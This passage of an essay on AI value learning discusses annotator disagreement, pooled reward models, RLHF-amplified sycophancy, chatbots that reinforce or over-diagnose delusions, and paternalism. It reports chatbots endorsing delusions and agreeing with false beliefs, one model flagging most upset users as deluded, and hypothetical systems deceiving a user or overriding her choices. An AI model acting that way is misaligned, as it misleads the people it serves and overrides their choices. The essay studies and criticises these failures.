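Some projects measure quality by agreement. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) describes one that asked native speakers of several languages whether texts were inappropriate in their values. The project planted ten texts that were very likely to be judged inappropriate in each batch of fifty, and accepted the work in a language if the speakers judged more than 95 per cent of the planted texts inappropriate. It discarded any text on which two speakers' judgments were irreconcilable. The planted texts are a sensible check on carelessness,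 but a careful speaker who disagreed about them would also fail, and discarding the disputed texts removes the cases where people's values differ most.

### Letting people judge their own answers

An alternative is to ask each annotator which of their own answers they still stand by. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built the *VariErr NLI* dataset this way to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and said whether the first made the second true, false or neither. They could choose more than one label and explained each choice in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explained labels.

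At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. They may not have remembered which were theirs. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error only if everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation.

In one example, the first statement is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second statement as true, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but later took this back. Another marked it as false because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars. She also changed her mind, presumably because a price that *might* be as low as 5 cents might also be higher. Two of her three colleagues still found her explanation sensible,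 so whether her label counts as an error depends on whether she or they judge it.

Authors stood by 89 per cent of their explained labels. At least two of the three other annotators approved 83 per cent. The difference was larger once the researchers had merged identical labels for the same pair:

| Who decides | Labels kept, out of 878 | Labels struck out |
|---|---|---|
| The people who gave the label | 749 | 129 |
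| Their colleagues | 642 | 236 |

Letting other annotators decide would therefore have removed nearly twice as many labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also ranked the labels by how few approvals they got from other annotators. Of the 100 least popular labels, the annotators who gave them judged 47 to be errors, compared with about 15 in 100 labels chosen at random. Unpopularity was evidence of a mistake, but annotators still defended more than half of these 100 labels.

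This suits Mara much better than a reliability score does. She could write down why she refused the boiler loan, and a month later read her explanation among other people's. If she had written that the debt would double, a neighbour's arithmetic might well lead her to disown that reason, but she could keep the view that lenders shouldn't profit from need, however many neighbours disagreed.

The method has weaknesses. Annotators saw everyone's reasons before they judged their own, so some may have given way to the group instead of spotting a mistake. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes a similar second round for political posts, in which validators either picked the soundest of the earlier interpretations or wrote their own. That round moved some contested posts towards the majority's reading. The method can also miss mistakes, because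 a person who misreads a sentence the same way twice will approve the misreading. There were only four annotators, all trained in linguistics or studying it, and their task was much less personal than a question about how to live.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the data using two definitions of error. When an error meant a label that departed from the consensus, the odds of error were nine times higher for ambiguous pairs than for clear ones. When it meant a label that its author later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs. The ninefold figure is partly a product of the method, because the researchers identified ambiguity from the pattern of labels. The second result suggests that people were surest of their own readings where others read the text differently.

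Some annotators also consistently found one another's reasoning more convincing than other people's. Chew and colleagues conclude that several coherent points of view explain the data better than a single truth with some noise. They add that this doesn't prove that every point of view is legitimate. Two annotators might agree because they share a bad habit, such as relying too much on whether the statements contain the same words. Likewise, a stable view that Mara shares with a few other people could still be mistaken.

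Having people explain and reassess every label is expensive, so *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both tasks. In the first round, the models too readily produced arguments for nearly every possible label. In the second, the best model ranked the human labels by how likely they were to be errors, and 31 of its top 100 were labels that the annotators who gave them had rejected. That is twice as many as chance would give, but well short of the 47 that fellow annotators found.

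Zuo and colleagues then tested how well a system trained on the cleaned labels could predict the answers of 100 other people. Its predictions got worse when they removed labels that the people who wrote them had rejected. When they instead removed labels that the language models had rejected, the system named the right labels more often, though it seldom got closer to the proportions in which people chose them. They present this as a success for the models. But if some of the 100 people had made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels, removing those mistakes would make the labels more accurate while making the 100 people's answers harder to predict. Zuo and colleagues also warn that the models may introduce social biases that marginalize minority perspectives.

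### One reward model for everybody

Developers who train chatbots on people's comparisons usually pool the comparisons without recording who made each one, and fit a single reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what happens to differences between people when developers do this.

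"Distributional Preference Learning" uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the data. In one example, a chatbot advises school students on paying for college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to a poorer student and −1 to a richer one, and that 80 per cent of users are richer. On average it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But an answer that includes it wins only 20 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores the answer without it higher.

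Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a pooled reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule:

Borda count of a = average, over the possible answers b, of the share of people who prefer a to b

Each person's preference counts the same, however strongly they hold it. If 98 per cent of users slightly prefer advice to take the cheapest loan, and 2 per cent couldn't act on that advice in good conscience, the reward model will score that advice higher. Mara would get the same advice, with no sign that anybody had objected.

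A better analysis of the comparisons would not solve this in general. Suppose the grant information were worth only 1 to the poorer students. Its average value would then be 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so the chatbot should leave it out, but every user would make the same comparisons as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of the answers from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

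They acknowledge that ignoring how much people care has the advantage of stopping a few people with extreme wishes from dictating the result, as the 1 per cent who wanted everyone else in hell could do in one version of Yudkowsky's proposal. But under a Borda count, people can still game the result by misreporting their preferences.

Their proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of values instead of a single number. A wide range means something missing from the data is affecting people's judgments. They tested it on a collection in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the system which was which. When they trained it on only one kind of comparison, the information available to the system accounted for 89 or 77 per cent of the variation in value, depending on the kind. When they mixed the two, that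 share fell to 53 per cent, so the system had detected that something was missing.

A designer can then choose answers that do well even at the bottom of their range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model rated the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of the prompts. One of their models, which scored each answer by the bottom of its range, did so for 13 per cent, and was nearly as good as the ordinary model at recognizing helpful answers to harmless questions. When giving loan advice, such a cautious system might mention the fee-based loan as well as the cheapest one.

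The value learner still couldn't determine why opinions about the cheapest loan varied. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both irrational decisions and differences in values as hidden context, so a wide range of opinions might come from people who object to interest, people who panic, or both.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, describes a *perspectivist* movement that wants to keep annotators' differing opinions instead of reducing them to one label. Kohli found that a model trained on the full spread of 100 people's answers predicted which items people would disagree about better than one trained on the majority's answer, with correlations with actual disagreement of 0.64 and 0.49 respectively. Getting most of this benefit took 20 to 50 annotators per item.

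That may be too few for very rare views. If 2 per cent of people object to interest, a random group of 20 has only a 33 per cent chance of including any of them, and a group of 50 has a 64 per cent chance. A system that did learn the 2 per cent figure could allow for people like Mara without knowing that she was one of them.

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) goes further and uses the data of Weber-Genzel and colleagues to model how each annotator reasons. A learner that did this for Mara would record her refusals and reasons as her own instead of losing them among everyone else's. But it would record panic as faithfully as conviction, so it would still need another way to tell them apart.

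### When most people share the mistake

Comparison can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose Mara's neighbours are choosing between two loans of £3,000 at 5 per cent. The five-year loan costs £57 a month and about £3,400 in all, while the ten-year loan costs £32 a month and about £3,800 in all. Most choose the ten-year loan because they assume the smaller monthly payment makes it cheaper. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to recommend it, and Dawid and Skene's method would rate the one neighbour who had added up the payments as less reliable. If the neighbours had to explain their choices and read her explanation, many would probably switch, which is a good reason to collect explanations as well as votes.

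Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a real case of systems learning a common bias as a value. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Raters may prefer an agreeable answer because it seems more supportive or because they share the false belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, but haven't tested this.

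They show how a mild preference can grow. Suppose that raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects her 60 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann formula then gives agreement a higher reward, by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training favours answers with higher rewards, and in the simplest case

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(s × 0.41)

where s measures how hard the training pushes. If the chatbot agreed with false beliefs 20 per cent of the time beforehand, the old odds were 0.25. With s = 5, the new odds are about 1.9, so it now agrees about 65 per cent of the time, which is more often than the raters preferred agreement in the first place.

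To see how common this is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and keep the one with the highest score. Having more replies to choose from made the chatbot more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. Reward models therefore often score corrections higher, but a developer can't count on this even for questions of fact.

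They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from making the chatbot more sycophantic and otherwise changes the training as little as possible. But someone has to tell the system which beliefs are false, and the raters can't be relied on to do that because their judgments produced the bias. The designers can check whether Mara's debt would double, but not whether charging interest is wrong. If they listed her conviction as a false belief anyway, the penalty would train the chatbot to argue with her.

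## When unusual beliefs are read as illness

A chatbot that argues with Mara at least treats her rule as a view she might defend. It could instead *pathologize* the rule, which means taking it as a sign of disorder and ignoring the reasons for it. This is harder to answer than ordinary disagreement, because a chatbot that takes Mara's objection to interest as a symptom may take her arguments for it as symptoms too.

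Psychiatrists have tried to separate illness from eccentricity for much longer than engineers have. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) defines a delusion as a belief that doesn't change even when the evidence conflicts with it, a definition taken from DSM-5, the main American diagnostic manual. By that definition alone, many people's religious and political beliefs would count as delusions. The manual's glossary therefore exempts beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith.

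Suppose Mara believes that her dead grandmother warned her in a dream never to pay interest. If her church teaches that the dead send such warnings, a psychiatrist who follows the manual won't call the belief a delusion. If she arrived at it alone, the exemption doesn't cover her, although she believes the same thing on the same evidence. A good psychiatrist would still ask how she came to believe it, whether she is sleeping, and whether the dream has taken over her life, questions a churchgoer might never have to answer.

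The exemption makes sense as a rule of thumb. Most of us pick up our beliefs from the people around us, so a strange belief that someone learned that way is weak evidence about the state of her mind. A belief that nobody taught her needs another explanation, and illness is a possible one. Rarity is evidence of illness here, just as unpopularity was evidence that an annotator had made a mistake.

It is weak evidence, though, and the exemption protects groups whether or not they are right. Breatharians have teachers and followers, so a man they convinced that he can live without food can point to a subculture, even if the belief kills him. A religion that began with one person's revelation would have had no protection until somebody else believed it. The exemption also doesn't say how large a subculture has to be. People who think strangers are beaming thoughts into their heads have found one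 another online, and it is unclear whether that should make their belief any less of a delusion.

Mara's conviction that interest is wrong is also somewhat less likely to be judged a delusion because it is a value judgment. The glossary counts a value judgment as a delusion only if it is too extreme to be credible. Popes have condemned interest, so her conviction should be credible enough. But what a psychiatrist finds credible also depends on what other people believe, so a value that nobody had held before would be more likely to be judged a delusion.

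### Two diagnoses that went wrong

Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Psychiatrists based this largely on the gay people they met, who were mostly patients and therefore mostly unhappy. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay and 30 straight men, none of them in treatment. Experts who read the men's psychological test results without knowing which men were gay could not tell the two groups apart. The association's trustees removed the diagnosis in December 1973, and 58 per cent of the members who voted the following year supported the decision.

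One argument for the change was that a disorder should regularly cause distress or make it hard for a person to function. This is a better test than rarity, but distress can come from how others treat a person. This was true of many gay people, and it may be true of someone with an unpopular principle.

In the Soviet Union, psychiatrists diagnosed some political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed form of the illness that developed so slowly that a patient could seem well. Its signs could include stubbornness and a preoccupation with reforming society. In 1969 a panel in Tashkent examined Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who had criticized the government, and found him sane. A second panel, at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, decided he had a paranoid condition with reformist ideas, and the authorities confined him for years. American psychiatrists who examined him after he left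 the country found no mental illness.

A diagnosis like Grigorenko's is almost impossible to disprove. If he kept his opinions, that counted as evidence that they were fixed, and if he gave them up, that counted as evidence that the treatment had worked. A learner reasons in much the same way if it attributes Mara's steady refusals to a fixed error and takes each new refusal as confirmation.

### Chatbots that go along with a delusion

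Treating a sick person as if they were healthy can also do serious harm. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond when distress and delusion occur together. They developed 30 fictional personas from 40 public reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Each persona held one of three beliefs: that the chatbot was conscious or godlike, that it was their exclusive romantic or emotional partner, or that they had a divine mission or had found a hidden truth.

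A language model played each persona over 16 exchanges, beginning with casual talk and ending with thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. It played every persona twice, once with the delusion and once without, at the same levels of distress. Comparing the two versions shows how much the delusion itself changes a chatbot's replies. The full study had 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. Another language model scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well with those of human annotators.

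The table gives the share of replies in the final, most dangerous phase that directed the user to professional or social support.

| Chatbot | Distress only | Distress with a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29% | 6% |

The first two are commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the others are open models that anyone can download. Across the full delusional conversations, the commercial models endorsed the delusion or carried on without addressing it in fewer than 5 per cent of replies. The figure was 41 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B and 53 to 61 per cent for the three smaller open models. When one persona, who believed she was in a relationship with the chatbot, said she had skipped lunch to keep talking to it, OLMo replied that a good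 chat can be the best nourishment.

Even the weaker models usually detected the distress. When Aquilina and colleagues asked each chatbot to assess it, the chatbots rated it as moderate, the highest level available, in at least 88 per cent of the late messages with a delusion and 94 per cent of those without. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that has accepted a user's premises for several turns is less able to depart from them in a crisis. In delusional conversations, longer runs of unchallenged premises went with fewer referrals to help (a correlation of −0.44), while in the others they went with slightly more (+0.26). But these figures pool six very different chatbots, so part of the pattern may only reflect that the weaker ones both accept more premises and intervene less.

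The study used simulated users and covered three kinds of delusion, which didn't include the fear of persecution. Even so, it is good evidence that a system that respects every unusual belief will fail some people badly.

### Missed delusions and false alarms

An obvious remedy is to have the chatbot first decide whether the user is deluded. Aquilina and colleagues had the four open models do this before each reply, then write themselves advice on how to respond. The average score in delusional conversations fell from 0.88 to 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 2 means fully endorsing the delusion. The score hardly changed when the models assessed only the user's distress.

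The remedy depends on the model's judgment, and the four models went wrong in very different ways.

| Open model | Delusional messages it missed | Other messages it flagged as delusional |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 80% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 62% |

OLMo rarely mistook a well person for a deluded one because it rarely detected delusions. Llama-3.1-8B caught nearly all the delusions, but it also flagged most of the messages from people who were only upset. Qwen told the two apart well when asked, but it had hardly ever acted on a delusion without being asked.

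The 62 per cent was measured on one small open model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did not take this test, so we can't infer from it how the strongest systems would do. We also can't infer how often any model would flag a sane person with a strange conviction, because the messages without a delusion came mostly from people with ordinary troubles. The rate for people like Mara could well be higher. People found the distinction difficult too. When two raters with training in clinical psychology read a sample of the simulated messages, their agreement with the intended labels was 0.81 for distress but only 0.57 for delusion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

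One false alarm involved a persona much closer to Mara. This persona was a 50-year-old former teacher who had joined an online spirituality community and was arguing with her sister about their sick mother. She wanted to try lavender oil and burning sage, and felt that the doctors had given up on her mother's spirit. Llama-3.1-8B classified this as a spiritual or messianic delusion, partly because she seemed so convinced. It generated advice to challenge her gently, then a reply asking what made her think the doctors were giving up.

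According to the classifier's instructions, that category was for people who believe they have a divine mission or have discovered a hidden truth, and she had claimed neither. The instructions also lacked anything like the psychiatrists' exemption for beliefs a person shares with her community, which might have helped her.

Aquilina and colleagues describe her as wanting to add these remedies to her mother's treatment, but in her message she wants them to replace the hospital's medicines. If she meant that, she may have been making a dangerous mistake about what lavender oil can do. It would have been a factual mistake, like Mara's if she thinks her debt will double, and not a sign of illness. Because the chatbot treated it as a delusion, it questioned her opinion of the doctors when it could have told her what might happen to her mother without the medicines.

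### Replies that suit most people

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* that errors like these can't be eliminated entirely. A language model tends to produce the reply that its training data makes most probable. That reply usually suits a user who means by her words what most people would mean and understands the answer as most people would. It may be wrong for someone who differs from most people in either respect.

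In the main example, a man with paranoid schizophrenia tells a chatbot that a drug cartel is after him and asks what to do. Advice to go to the police or into hiding would be sensible for most people who might write this, but it confirms his delusion. He might also read a threat into a harmless phrase such as "do everyone a favour, please".

Garcia and colleagues focus on patients whom ordinary replies would harm, but their argument also applies to people whom replies suited to those patients would harm. Suppose a developer retrains the chatbot on conversations with paranoid patients, so that it suggests seeing a doctor when someone talks about cartels. That reply suits the typical person in the new data, but a journalist who had received a threat in the post after publishing an article about a cartel would get the same suggestion when she needed the police.

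Checking the facts doesn't solve this, because the chatbot can't tell from a message whether a cartel is pursuing someone. Even if it knew a belief was false, it would still have to choose a response. Garcia and colleagues explain that a psychiatrist may acknowledge the patient's feelings, question the belief or steer the conversation elsewhere, depending on how upset the patient is and how much he trusts the psychiatrist.

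More data would help, but they think it would leave out the "atypically atypical", people who are unusual even among patients. They cite a count of 227 symptom combinations that qualify as major depression. They also imagine an anxious patient who is running out of medication during a snowstorm while her partner is stuck at work. A chatbot given her diagnosis might still tell her to call her partner, and make her feel more alone.

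A well person with a rare conviction resembles neither the general public nor the patients, so both kinds of training data may mislead a system about her. But she can explain herself if anyone asks, as the journalist can explain about her article, whereas someone in a crisis may be unable to describe what is wrong.

Garcia and colleagues recommend approving chatbots in stages, for one group of patients and one setting at a time, starting with mild conditions under close supervision. It would make sense for one of the groups to be healthy people with unusual beliefs. Otherwise, a chatbot could pass every stage by treating patients well, and nobody would know how it treats people who aren't ill.

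### What companies tell their chatbots to do

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells a model to affirm a user's feelings without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief that might lead to distress, and to look out for signs of delusion or mania. If a user calmly remarks that newscasters can read her thoughts, the model should show interest and ask whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what she was thinking. If she adds that this is causing her stress, the model should suggest talking to a clinician or someone she trusts.

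In another of the spec's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights wants to fly to Iceland the next day, see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots". The model should suggest rest rather than look up flights. Plenty of people book sudden trips to see the Northern Lights, and some of them talk about universal truths. The two sleepless nights are the best evidence of mania here, and they have nothing to do with how unusual the plan is.

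Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 similar instructions. If Claude notices signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, it should avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved, share its concerns openly, and perhaps suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person. Claude can't diagnose anyone. Under the instructions, reasonable disagreement with Claude doesn't count as detachment from reality.

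That last line could protect a lone dissenter better than the psychiatrists' exemption does, because it doesn't require anyone else to agree with her. Mara could reject everything Claude said about interest and still be covered. But Claude would have to judge whether her disagreement is reasonable just after she has told it that it is wrong.

Clinicians' advice doesn't fully agree with the companies' instructions. Reese and colleagues asked three psychologists and two psychiatrists about replies to people with psychosis. They concluded that a chatbot should neither validate nor question a delusion, and should never label it as one. But OpenAI's model answer about the newscasters gently questions the belief. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes another example, in which the chatbot tells a frightened user that no aircraft can steal or insert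 thoughts. OpenAI reports that its clinical experts agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

The criteria Reese and colleagues used to test chatbots also can't detect overdiagnosis. Their 16 test messages were all adapted from descriptions of patients with psychosis, and one criterion was whether the reply suggested professional help. A chatbot that told every user to see a doctor would meet that criterion.

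Pushing back more often also has drawbacks. In a post about its Claude 4.5 models, Anthropic reports testing them on old conversations in which an earlier model may have been too agreeable. Haiku changed course 37 per cent of the time and Opus 10 per cent. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasized pushback. It found that this pushback could feel excessive to users, and says it reduced the tendency in Opus. Aquilina and colleagues found Haiku safe, but more dismissive of users' emotions than GPT-5.5, which was about as safe.

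Some users have complained that chatbots treat them as possible patients. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald objects to a reminder that Anthropic adds to long conversations with Claude. He says it told Claude to stop praising ideas, evaluate them critically and watch for signs of mania or psychosis, and that users could read it in the log of Claude's reasoning. According to him, people who had been working productively felt watched and began to doubt themselves. The article is an opinion piece quoting one unnamed user, so it is evidence that the complaint exists, but not of how common it is or how often Claude misjudged anyone.

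Fitzgerald wants such safeguards to work invisibly if companies have them. That would spare people's feelings, but a person whom the system had misjudged would not know why its tone had changed, so they could not object to the judgment. Outsiders already see only part of what Claude is told, because Anthropic publishes the core instructions but not the blocks it adds for particular features (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*).

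### Why most alarms are false when a condition is rare

OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of its users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) reports that other researchers found a comparable rate of severe "reality distortion potential" in conversations with Claude. At such low rates, even a good detector mostly flags people who are well. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote, which explains that a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

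Take a million users, and suppose that 700 of them are ill and 999,300 are well. A detector flags 95 per cent of the people who are ill and 5 per cent of those who are well. The odds that a flagged person is ill are

(number ill ÷ number well) × (share of ill people flagged ÷ share of well people flagged)

which comes to (700 ÷ 999,300) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.013, or about 1 in 75. The detector flags 665 people who are ill and nearly 50,000 who aren't.

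| Ill people flagged | Well people flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that a flagged person is ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 665 | 49,965 | 1.3% |
| 99% | 1% | 693 | 9,993 | 6.5% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 693 | 999 | 41% |

The detector in the first row would do very well in a clinic. If 300 of 1,000 patients had psychosis, it would flag 285 of them and 35 of the other 700, so 89 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A developer who tested it only on clinical cases might not expect the higher share of false alarms when the public used it.

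OpenAI's estimate may well be too low. Reese and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of people have psychotic disorders, although many of them will have no symptoms in a given week or won't mention them to a chatbot. Even if the true weekly rate were ten times OpenAI's figure, the chance in the first row would be only about 12 per cent.

These averages also don't show who gets the false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 of the million users are sane but have an unusual spiritual conviction, like the version of Mara who had the dream. If the detector flags half of them and 0.5 per cent of the other people who are well, its overall false-alarm rate is about 1 per cent, as in the second row. But half of its roughly 10,000 false alarms would fall on these users, who make up 1 per cent of the total.

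The developer might try to fix this by waiting for a second alarm. If false alarms were random, 87 per cent of the people flagged twice would be ill. But a believer who sets off the detector by talking about her grandmother's warning will probably set it off again the next time she talks about it. If all 5,000 flagged believers did so, only 12 per cent of the people flagged twice would be ill, and nearly all the rest would be believers.

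## When a system may act on its judgment that someone is mistaken

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. A chatbot that wrongly suggests that a believer see a doctor wastes her time and may insult her. A system with authority to sign contracts for Mara could take out the boiler loan before she could object.

*Paternalism* means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. Parents do it to their children all the time, but doing it to an adult needs a justification, and her being mistaken isn't enough.

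### Interfering with what people learn

A milder kind of interference controls what someone knows but leaves the decision to her. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed rules of evidence that let a judge keep jurors from hearing about a defendant's past crimes. The record may be accurate and relevant, but jurors tend to give it too much weight, so they may reach the right verdict more often without it. Goldman called withholding information for this reason *epistemic paternalism*.

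Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, adopts a later definition by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, under which an act is epistemically paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

- It interferes with a person's freedom to inquire in whatever way she sees fit.
- The person who interferes doesn't consult her about it.
- The purpose is to improve what she believes or understands.

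If Mara asks for a repayment schedule and the learner shows her one, it meets neither of the first two conditions. If the learner hides a newspaper story about a ruined borrower so that it won't strengthen her belief that debts double, it meets all three. Signing the loan for her would be ordinary paternalism, since it changes her finances but not her beliefs.

Ahlstrom-Vij argues in *Epistemic Paternalism* that we can't rely on ourselves to improve our own thinking. In one of Croce's examples, a health department requires doctors to use statistical models for diagnosis because doctors overestimate their own judgment. The same overconfidence would probably lead doctors to turn the models down if the department asked them first.

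Ahlstrom-Vij considers such interference justified if it passes two tests. First, the available evidence must make it highly likely that everyone affected will benefit, compared with the alternatives. Second, the interferer's other reasons, such as moral or practical ones, must not count against interfering. Hiding the story from Mara would probably fail the second test, because if she found out she would have good reason to stop trusting the system. Croce points out that the second test can be too strict, since even a trivial reason against interfering is enough to fail it. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that some interference might be justified without passing both tests.

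The main objection is that people have a right to run their own inquiries, even badly. Defenders reply that autonomy is one good among several, and that losing a little autonomy now may lead to more of it later. The second point is convincing when parents hide a joke history book from a child who can't yet tell it is a joke, but less so for Mara, who has read newspapers for decades.

Another objection is that the interferer may be wrong. Goldman required interferers to be experts, but Croce argues that expertise isn't enough, because someone can know a subject well without knowing what another person needs. He imagines a brilliant mathematician who advises a student to work through a solved problem for himself, forgets that she said so, and tells him the answer a week later.

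A learner could likewise know everything about loans and too little about Mara. Suppose the story it hid was about a lender her sister is about to use. Hiding it kept Mara from forming a false belief about her own loan, but also kept her from learning something she could have warned her sister about. To avoid this, the learner would have had to know everything Mara might use the story for.

### Correcting means and correcting ends

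Thaler and Sunstein call their approach *libertarian paternalism* because it steers people with reminders, labels and default settings but leaves every option open. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares this to a GPS device. The driver chooses the destination and the device recommends the best route, so he considers it paternalistic about means but not about ends. Sugden objects that a road atlas and a car mechanic would then be paternalistic too, so the word no longer means much. He seems right about the word, since a driver who switches on a GPS has asked for its advice, but the distinction between means and ends is still useful.

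*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives examples of machines that decline commands. A robot guide dog refuses its blind owner's command to go because going would be unsafe. The owner presumably wants to stay safe, so the robot is correcting a means. Another robot refuses to fetch its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. If he wants to stop drinking, the robot is again correcting a means, but if he has decided to carry on, it is overruling an end. The paper proposes letting the user override the robot's objection. This would let the owner keep drinking if he has decided to, but it would also let him get the beer during a lapse if he is trying to stop.

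If Mara refuses the loan because she thinks the debt will double, telling her that she would repay £3,400 corrects a mistake about means. But if she refuses because she thinks interest is wrong, getting her to sign would overrule one of her ends.

Whether the learner may act also depends on how it would act. It could inform Mara by giving her the repayment schedule. It could try to persuade her by arguing that a credit union exploits nobody or, less fairly, by mentioning her children's cold bedrooms every evening until she signs. It could also withhold the newspaper story, or override her and sign the contract itself. If the learner is wrong, Mara can still ignore the schedule or reject the argument, but she can't weigh a story she never sees, and she may be bound by the contract for five years.

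Even giving someone information can be paternalistic if she has said she doesn't want it, as some patients say about their diagnoses. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock uses deception to pose a dilemma. If true beliefs matter because they make people's lives go better, then giving people false beliefs that do the same is justified too. Doctors could then pass off sugar pills as medicine, and governments could exaggerate the dangers of drugs. If true beliefs matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why that would justify interfering with a competent adult.

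A learner that aimed only at Mara's welfare could easily end up deceiving her, for example by describing the £400 of interest as a fee. She might then sign, enjoy a warm house, save £1,600 and never find out that she had done something she believes is wrong.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein's standard seems to rule this out. They say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016) argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that they switch between two meanings of this phrase.

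A person's "own judgment" sometimes means the judgment she would make if she were free of error. This definition covers many cases, but it lets an outsider decide what counts as an error. Sugden describes a man, Bill, who eats a fatty diet for years and thinks it sensible. Experts may say that a better-informed Bill would eat differently, but Bill himself hasn't judged his diet to be a mistake. Similarly, an official could declare Mara wrong by her own judgment while she was still defending her view. The economists' critique of the inner rational agent applies here too, because the official may be appealing to an error-free version of Mara who doesn't exist.

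At other times they mean a judgment the person really makes but fails to act on. At a dinner party, Thaler took away a bowl of cashews that was ruining his guests' appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that the guests wanted this nudge, but he doubts that such cases are common. He imagines asking Jane why she usually picks cake over fruit. She might say that she can't resist cake, that she loves sweet food and doesn't care to live to a great age, or that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives. Some of these are poor reasons, but only with the first would she be admitting that she fails to act on her own judgment.

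Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent said they did. Sugden replies that the question covered any issue, however small, and began by telling people that many others have one. He would prefer to count people who choose to restrain themselves, and cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, about 3,000 of whom (roughly 0.1 per cent) locked their accounts each week with a "panic button". This measures commitment better, but it misses gamblers who wish they could stop and can't bring themselves to press the button.

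The standard works worst when the nudge changes the judgment. In one of Sunstein's examples, a doctor tells Thomas how much he could lose by not having an operation, and Thomas has it. If the doctor had stressed what he could lose by having it, Thomas would have declined. Sunstein supposes that Thomas would be content either way. He concedes that someone must then ask directly which outcome is better for Thomas, but says the standard still excludes outcomes that Thomas would dislike.

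Sugden answers that Thomas may not stay content. If he reads a website just before surgery that stresses the risks, he may wish he had refused. His judgment depends on how the choice is presented, so we can't use it to decide how to present the choice.

Sunstein is right that the standard rules some things out, but it rules out too little to protect Mara from a system that can change her mind. If she asks for a reminder to compare loans and is glad when it comes, it is fair to say that she wanted it. But if she is grateful only after months of messages about cold bedrooms, her gratitude may just show that the messages persuaded her.

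### When to override, ask or leave alone

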